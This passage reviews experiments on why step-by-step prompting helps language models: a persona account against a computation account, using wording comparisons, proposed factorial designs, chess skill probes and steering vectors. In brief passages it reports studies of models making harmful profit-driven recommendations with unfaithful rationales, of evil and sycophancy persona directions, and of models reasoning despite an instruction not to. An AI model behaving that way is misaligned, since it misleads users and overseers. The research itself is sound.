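To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to change either the apparent author or the reasoning steps while keeping the other fixed. None of the experiments described so far does this fully. Kojima and colleagues came closest by comparing 16 ways to begin the model's answer.

### The comparison of wordings

Kojima and colleagues put each wording at the start of text-davinci-002's answer to the 600 problems in MultiArith.

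| Wording | Type | % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | Asks for reasoning | 78.7 |
| First, | Asks for reasoning | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | Asks for reasoning | 74.5 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | Asks for reasoning | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | Asks for reasoning | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | Asks for reasoning | 70.3 |
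| Let's think | Asks for reasoning | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | Asks for reasoning | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | Asks for reasoning | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | Misleading | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | Misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | Misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | Misleading | 9.3 |
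| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | Irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | Irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | Irrelevant | 13.1 |
| No added wording | – | 17.7 |

Every wording that encouraged reasoning raised accuracy by at least 28 points, and no other wording raised it by more than about one. The single word "First," did almost as well as the best phrase. It doesn't mention the author's care or competence, but it naturally leads into a list of steps. Adding a hint about the author to the best phrase, either "realistic" or "like a detective", lowered accuracy by about 8 points. These results fit the computation account slightly better than the persona account. But a detective isn't an obvious expert in arithmetic, and careful writers may use "First," more often than careless ones.

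The sample outputs show why the low scores do little to distinguish the accounts. In one problem, Megan has 11 pieces of candy, gets 5 more and eats 8 a day, so the candy lasts 2 days. After "Don't think. Just feel." the model answered 8 days without any working. That wording suggests a less careful author and also removes the steps, so all three accounts predict a low score. When told to give steps and an incorrect answer, the model wrote steps, but they were wrong. It calculated that 3 pieces would be left over each day and eventually answered 4. The computation account predicts failure here too, and text-davinci-002 may have been following the instruction.

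Kojima and colleagues also placed worked examples from CommonsenseQA before arithmetic problems. These examples should suggest a careful author, but they contain no arithmetic to copy. On MultiArith they raised accuracy only from 17.7% to 27.0%, compared with 88.2% for worked arithmetic examples. On AQuA they raised it from 22.4% to 31.9%, more than half the way to the 39.0% reached with AQuA's own examples. AQuA and CommonsenseQA are both multiple-choice, so the answer format probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

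All 16 wordings are in plain English, but informal experiments from the same year changed the voice much more. goodside (2022) posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step as a pirate, as Jar-Jar Binks from *Star Wars*, and as Chaucer explaining sorting algorithms in Middle English. Other answers took the form of a chat log or Batman fan fiction. A pirate is not a typical author of correct mathematics, so if steps in a pirate's voice helped as much as ordinary ones, that would be hard to explain under the persona account. These anecdotes show that a model can write steps in an unlikely voice, but they were not scored, so they don't show how often those steps lead to the right answer.

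### A factorial experiment on a base model

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, would include the two missing conditions: a competent author who gives only answers and a careless author who writes out steps. It should use a base model, because post-training makes a model more likely to write like one kind of author.

The prompt could be a page from a pupil's workbook, with last year's exam result at the top and eight solved problems before the new one. The experimenter would vary three things:

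- The exam result is 96% or 31%, which serves as the author cue.
- The pupil gives no rationale, a rationale before each answer, or a rationale after it.
- The eight earlier answers are all right or all wrong.

This gives 12 combinations. An exam result is stronger evidence about the author than a stated role. Each wrong solution should contain a different plausible mistake, so that the model can't just copy one error. Earlier studies lack the prompt in which the rationale comes first and the answers are wrong.

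The table gives the predictions of the pure version of each account.

| Comparison | Persona | Correlation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low exam result, no rationale | High result is better | No difference | No difference |
| Right or wrong earlier answers, no rationale | Right answers are better | Little difference | No difference |
| Rationale before or after the answer | No difference | Before is better | Before is better |
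| Rationale before the answer, earlier answers wrong | Low accuracy | Gain mostly survives | Gain survives if the new steps are sound |
| Empty rationale before the answer | Gain if it suggests care | Gain | No gain |

The last row is an extra condition, because the 12 combinations don't separate the correlation account from the computation account. The model needs a passage that reads like reasoning but doesn't work out any of the answer. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that could produce one. The prompt asks the model to restate the problem using words such as "First" and "Therefore", but without any calculations, and then to give the answer.

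Mixed versions of the persona account are harder to test. If careful authors benefit more from their steps than careless ones do, the effect of the steps depends on the author. Statisticians call this an interaction:

I = [A(competent, before) − A(competent, after)] − [A(careless, before) − A(careless, after)]

Here A is the model's accuracy for a given author cue and rationale position. The comparison condition puts the rationale after the answer, where it should suggest an equally careful author but gives the model no steps to use in reaching the answer.

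The following numbers are invented. Suppose the exam result makes the odds of a careful author 9:1 or 1:9, and explaining the answers, whether before or after giving them, multiplies those odds by 6. As in the earlier example, careful authors are right 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. In the mixed version, careful authors are right 95% of the time when they write steps first. In the computation version, the model is right 30% of the time without steps and 70% with them, whoever the author is. All earlier answers are right.

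| Account and author cue | No rationale (%) | After (%) | Before (%) | Before minus after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure persona, competent | 74 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
| Pure persona, careless | 26 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| Mixed persona, competent | 74 | 79 | 94 | 15 |
| Mixed persona, careless | 26 | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| Computation, either author | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |

The interaction is about 9 points in the mixed version and zero in the other two. The pure persona and computation accounts differ in the last column, where the persona account predicts no gain from putting the steps first and the computation account predicts a gain of 40 points.

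Now suppose that replacing the right earlier answers with wrong ones divides the odds that the author is careful by 9. With the high exam result and no rationale, the odds become 1:1. Accuracy then falls from 74% to 50% on the pure persona account but stays at 30% on the computation account.

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If every condition used all of them, the standard error of the interaction would be a little over 2 points, so an effect of 9 points would be easy to detect. But if the problems are so hard that the model almost never answers correctly without steps, a more reliable author can't improve its direct answers, and the comparison without rationales would be uninformative.

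A positive interaction could arise because the author cue changes how the model uses its steps or because it changes which steps the model writes. The experimenter could separate these explanations by placing the same sound rationale under both exam results and asking only for the answer. In the notation of the first equation, this keeps *r* fixed in p(a | q, t, r) and changes *t*. If the answer still depends on the exam result, the author cue does more than change which steps the model writes.

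### Training on a made-up corpus

No prompt experiment can show what the model learned from its training text, because nobody has counted how often worked-out text is correct. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem. Joshi and colleagues did this with made-up arithmetic, but each of their problems took a single operation. The test needs problems too long to solve in one pass, such as the puzzle of the ball under one of five cups.

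Each training document would name an author, list some swaps and give the ball's final position, with or without the position after every swap. Suppose reliable authors are right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30%, whether or not they write steps. The experimenter could then vary how often each group writes steps:

| Version of the corpus | Reliable authors who write steps (%) | Unreliable authors who write steps (%) | Correct with steps (%) | Correct without steps (%) |
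|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps go with right answers | 80 | 20 | 78 | 42 |
| Steps are independent | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Steps go with wrong answers | 20 | 80 | 42 | 78 |

These percentages assume equal numbers of documents from each group. After training, the experimenter would give each model new lists of swaps with no author's name and compare its accuracy with and without steps.

The version where steps go with wrong answers is the most informative. On short lists, which the network can solve directly, both the persona account and the correlation account predict that steps will lower accuracy. On long lists, the network's direct answers should be close to guessing, which is right 20% of the time with five cups. If steps still raise accuracy on these lists, the gain can't come from imitating a more reliable author or from a learned link between steps and correct answers.

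The computation account would be much less plausible if steps failed to help on long lists even when the model wrote them correctly, or if steps helped only in the version where worked-out text was more reliable.

Naming a reliable author would help to separate the other two accounts. In all three versions, as in the careful-author world described earlier, style gives no further information about accuracy once the author is known. A model that infers authors should therefore not be influenced by the presence of steps once the author is named. If steps still changed accuracy on short lists, that would be evidence against the pure persona account and for a learned association with style. If naming the author removed the effect, that would be evidence against a correlation account that doesn't involve authors.

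The way the model chooses its tokens could affect the result. An unreliable author who makes one mistake in a list of ten swaps still gets most of the steps right, so always picking the most probable next token might remove the errors and solve problems that the imitated author would get wrong. To measure imitation, the experimenter should sample tokens according to their probabilities.

It also matters when in training the models are tested. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a study of small transformers trained on rationales, found a phase of training in which the models gave correct final answers after incorrect steps. Testing only during that phase could make the steps look less useful than they later become. Even a clear result would show only what training on such text can produce. It might not apply to a model like GPT-3, which learned from text with far more kinds of authors and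 problems.

### Looking for the author inside the network

If a trigger phrase works by suggesting a more competent author, it should change something inside the network that tracks competence. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a representation of player skill in small transformers trained to predict the next character in 16 million records of human chess games. The records did not include the players' ratings, but a linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network.

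Karvonen then averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the activations, and adding or subtracting it should make the model play as if the players were stronger or weaker. This table shows how often the larger model beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level.

| Starting position | Unchanged (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
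|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

This is good evidence for part of the persona account. The model won 2.6 times as many games from the random positions, even though it wrote no steps and its weights stayed the same. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had made it predict the moves of weak players, although it could play better. From the normal position, adding skill helped little, while subtracting it made play much worse. Expert and ignorant roles had similar effects in language models. But the network could already find these stronger moves, so the limit on the pure persona account still applies.

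A similar test for language models would begin with a direction for competence. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from a base model. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do. They then subtracted the average activations for the opposite trait from those for the trait itself. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and still changed the behaviour of the post-trained model.

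The four traits don't include competence, but an experimenter could use the same method to look for a direction for competence, by comparing an Alex who checks every result with one who guesses. Both characters should give answers without steps, because otherwise the direction might represent written reasoning instead of competence. The experimenter should also check that adding the direction makes direct answers more accurate, as it did in chess.

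The next step is to see whether "Let's think step by step" moves the activations along this direction, and whether an irrelevant sentence of similar length does so less. The experimenter can then prevent the movement. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, *h* the activation with the trigger phrase and *h₀* the activation without it, the replacement is

h′ = h − [(h − h₀) · u] u

This returns the activation to its earlier position along *u* and changes nothing else. For later tokens, which have no counterpart in the run without the phrase, the experimenter would have to use an average value. On the pure persona account, the gain should disappear even if the model still writes steps, while on the computation account it should survive as long as the steps remain sound. If the intervention stops the model from writing steps at all, the test can't distinguish the accounts, and the experimenter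 would have to supply the same rationale with and without the intervention.

A direction that represents only competence may be difficult to find. *Steering at the Source* (2026) points out that the activations usually used for this purpose also carry information about knowledge and truthfulness, so holding a supposed competence direction fixed could remove facts that the model needs. The paper instead looks for the specific components that produce a persona.

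### What internal tests have found so far

He and colleagues ran a related experiment, but they looked for signs of reasoning rather than of an author. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. They identified features that changed when they asked the model for steps. Then they asked it for a direct answer and switched on one or a few of those features at the first token of the answer.

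A small internal change to Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it achieved with a step-by-step prompt. The average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83, compared with 234 for the step-by-step prompt. The internal change can therefore replace the prompt, but the model still wrote out some steps, so the result doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

He and colleagues also suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B while it followed a step-by-step prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1% even though the answers became slightly longer, so length alone clearly isn't enough to produce correct answers. But the model scored 34.5% without a step-by-step prompt, so the suppression did more than remove the benefit of the steps and may have damaged the model's arithmetic in general.

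The prompt for an empty rationale activated the feature in Llama-3.1-8B even less than a request for a direct answer did, so the feature tracks something other than words such as "First". It might still be related to a careful author, since "Solve carefully" also activated it. He et al. didn't test whether describing a competent author, without asking for reasoning, activates it too. That test would be a simple addition to their method.

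In *Improving LLM Reasoning through Interpretable Role-Playing Steering*, Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the imitated author. They found features that became more active when a prompt described the model as a mathematics teacher, then strengthened these features without using the description. With "Let's think step by step" in every prompt and no demonstrations, this raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.8, 3.7 and 4.4 points in the three models tested. Stating the role in words had mixed effects. On SVAMP, the best of five descriptions raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 37.5% to 75.3% but lowered Llama3.1-8B's from 59.8% to 54.6%.

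In these tests, the features linked to the role added a little to the benefit of the trigger phrase, possibly by improving the reasoning steps. In one problem, a buyer has $93 to spend on packs of DVDs that cost $107 each, with a $106 discount on each pack. The unchanged model divided 93 by 107. With the features strengthened, it subtracted the discount first and got the correct answer, 93 packs. An experiment would have to keep the reasoning steps fixed to show that the role affected the answer in any other way.

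*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a direction that makes a model use or ignore a written step when it computes the answer. Researchers could also apply this direction to sound steps to test the computation account without changing the text. If the model ignored its steps and the gain remained, the steps' content couldn't be the cause.

The most direct comparison of persona and rationale is still preliminary. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied harmful product recommendations by models prompted to maximise profit. They report a persona direction at layer 19 of 48 in Gemma-3-12B and say that the persona alone produces most of the answer. Replacing the content of the rationale affected the outcome about two-thirds as much as replacing the system prompt.

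If that figure is right, the persona and the written text both matter, and the persona matters somewhat more. So far the evidence is a summary on the website of Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. Its *Publications* page still lists the preprint as forthcoming. The task is also a choice between profit and safety, which the persona's values could decide. A word problem has the same correct answer whatever the author values, so the proportions could be very different for word problems.

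### Obstacles

Post-training makes author cues hard to use. Berczi and colleagues' Personascope tests measure how deeply a model adopts a persona. With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96 out of 1 for depth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.35. So if an author cue failed in a model like Claude, that would be weak evidence about how trigger phrases work in a base model.

A model can also adopt a persona's voice without its behaviour. When given examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but refused to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists. A model might similarly sound like a careless pupil and still calculate correctly. An experimenter should therefore confirm that a cue changes accuracy on easy questions that need no intermediate steps before drawing conclusions from it.

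Reasoning models write out steps without being asked, so they provide no natural condition without a rationale. Switching off their thinking mode may not be enough. When He and colleagues activated their features in Qwen3 models, the models wrote out their reasoning despite a command in the prompt not to think. Researchers can instead change parts of the reasoning process. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports directions that increase or reduce particular behaviors, such as going back to correct an earlier step or expressing uncertainty.

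Cues about the author and cues to write steps also overlap in ordinary language. "Solve carefully" describes a kind of author and asks for a way of working, and a prompt about a good mathematics teacher makes an explanation more likely. An exam result at the top of a page separates the two better, but pupils with high marks may also show more of their working. The experimenter therefore has to control, in every condition, whether the model writes steps.

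The persona account would remain impossible to distinguish from the computation account if its defenders defined the persona narrowly, as someone who gets the answer by working through the steps. Both accounts would then predict the same results for sound and damaged steps. Their predictions would differ only if the imitated person's competence also affected answers given without steps, or changed the answer when the steps stayed the same.
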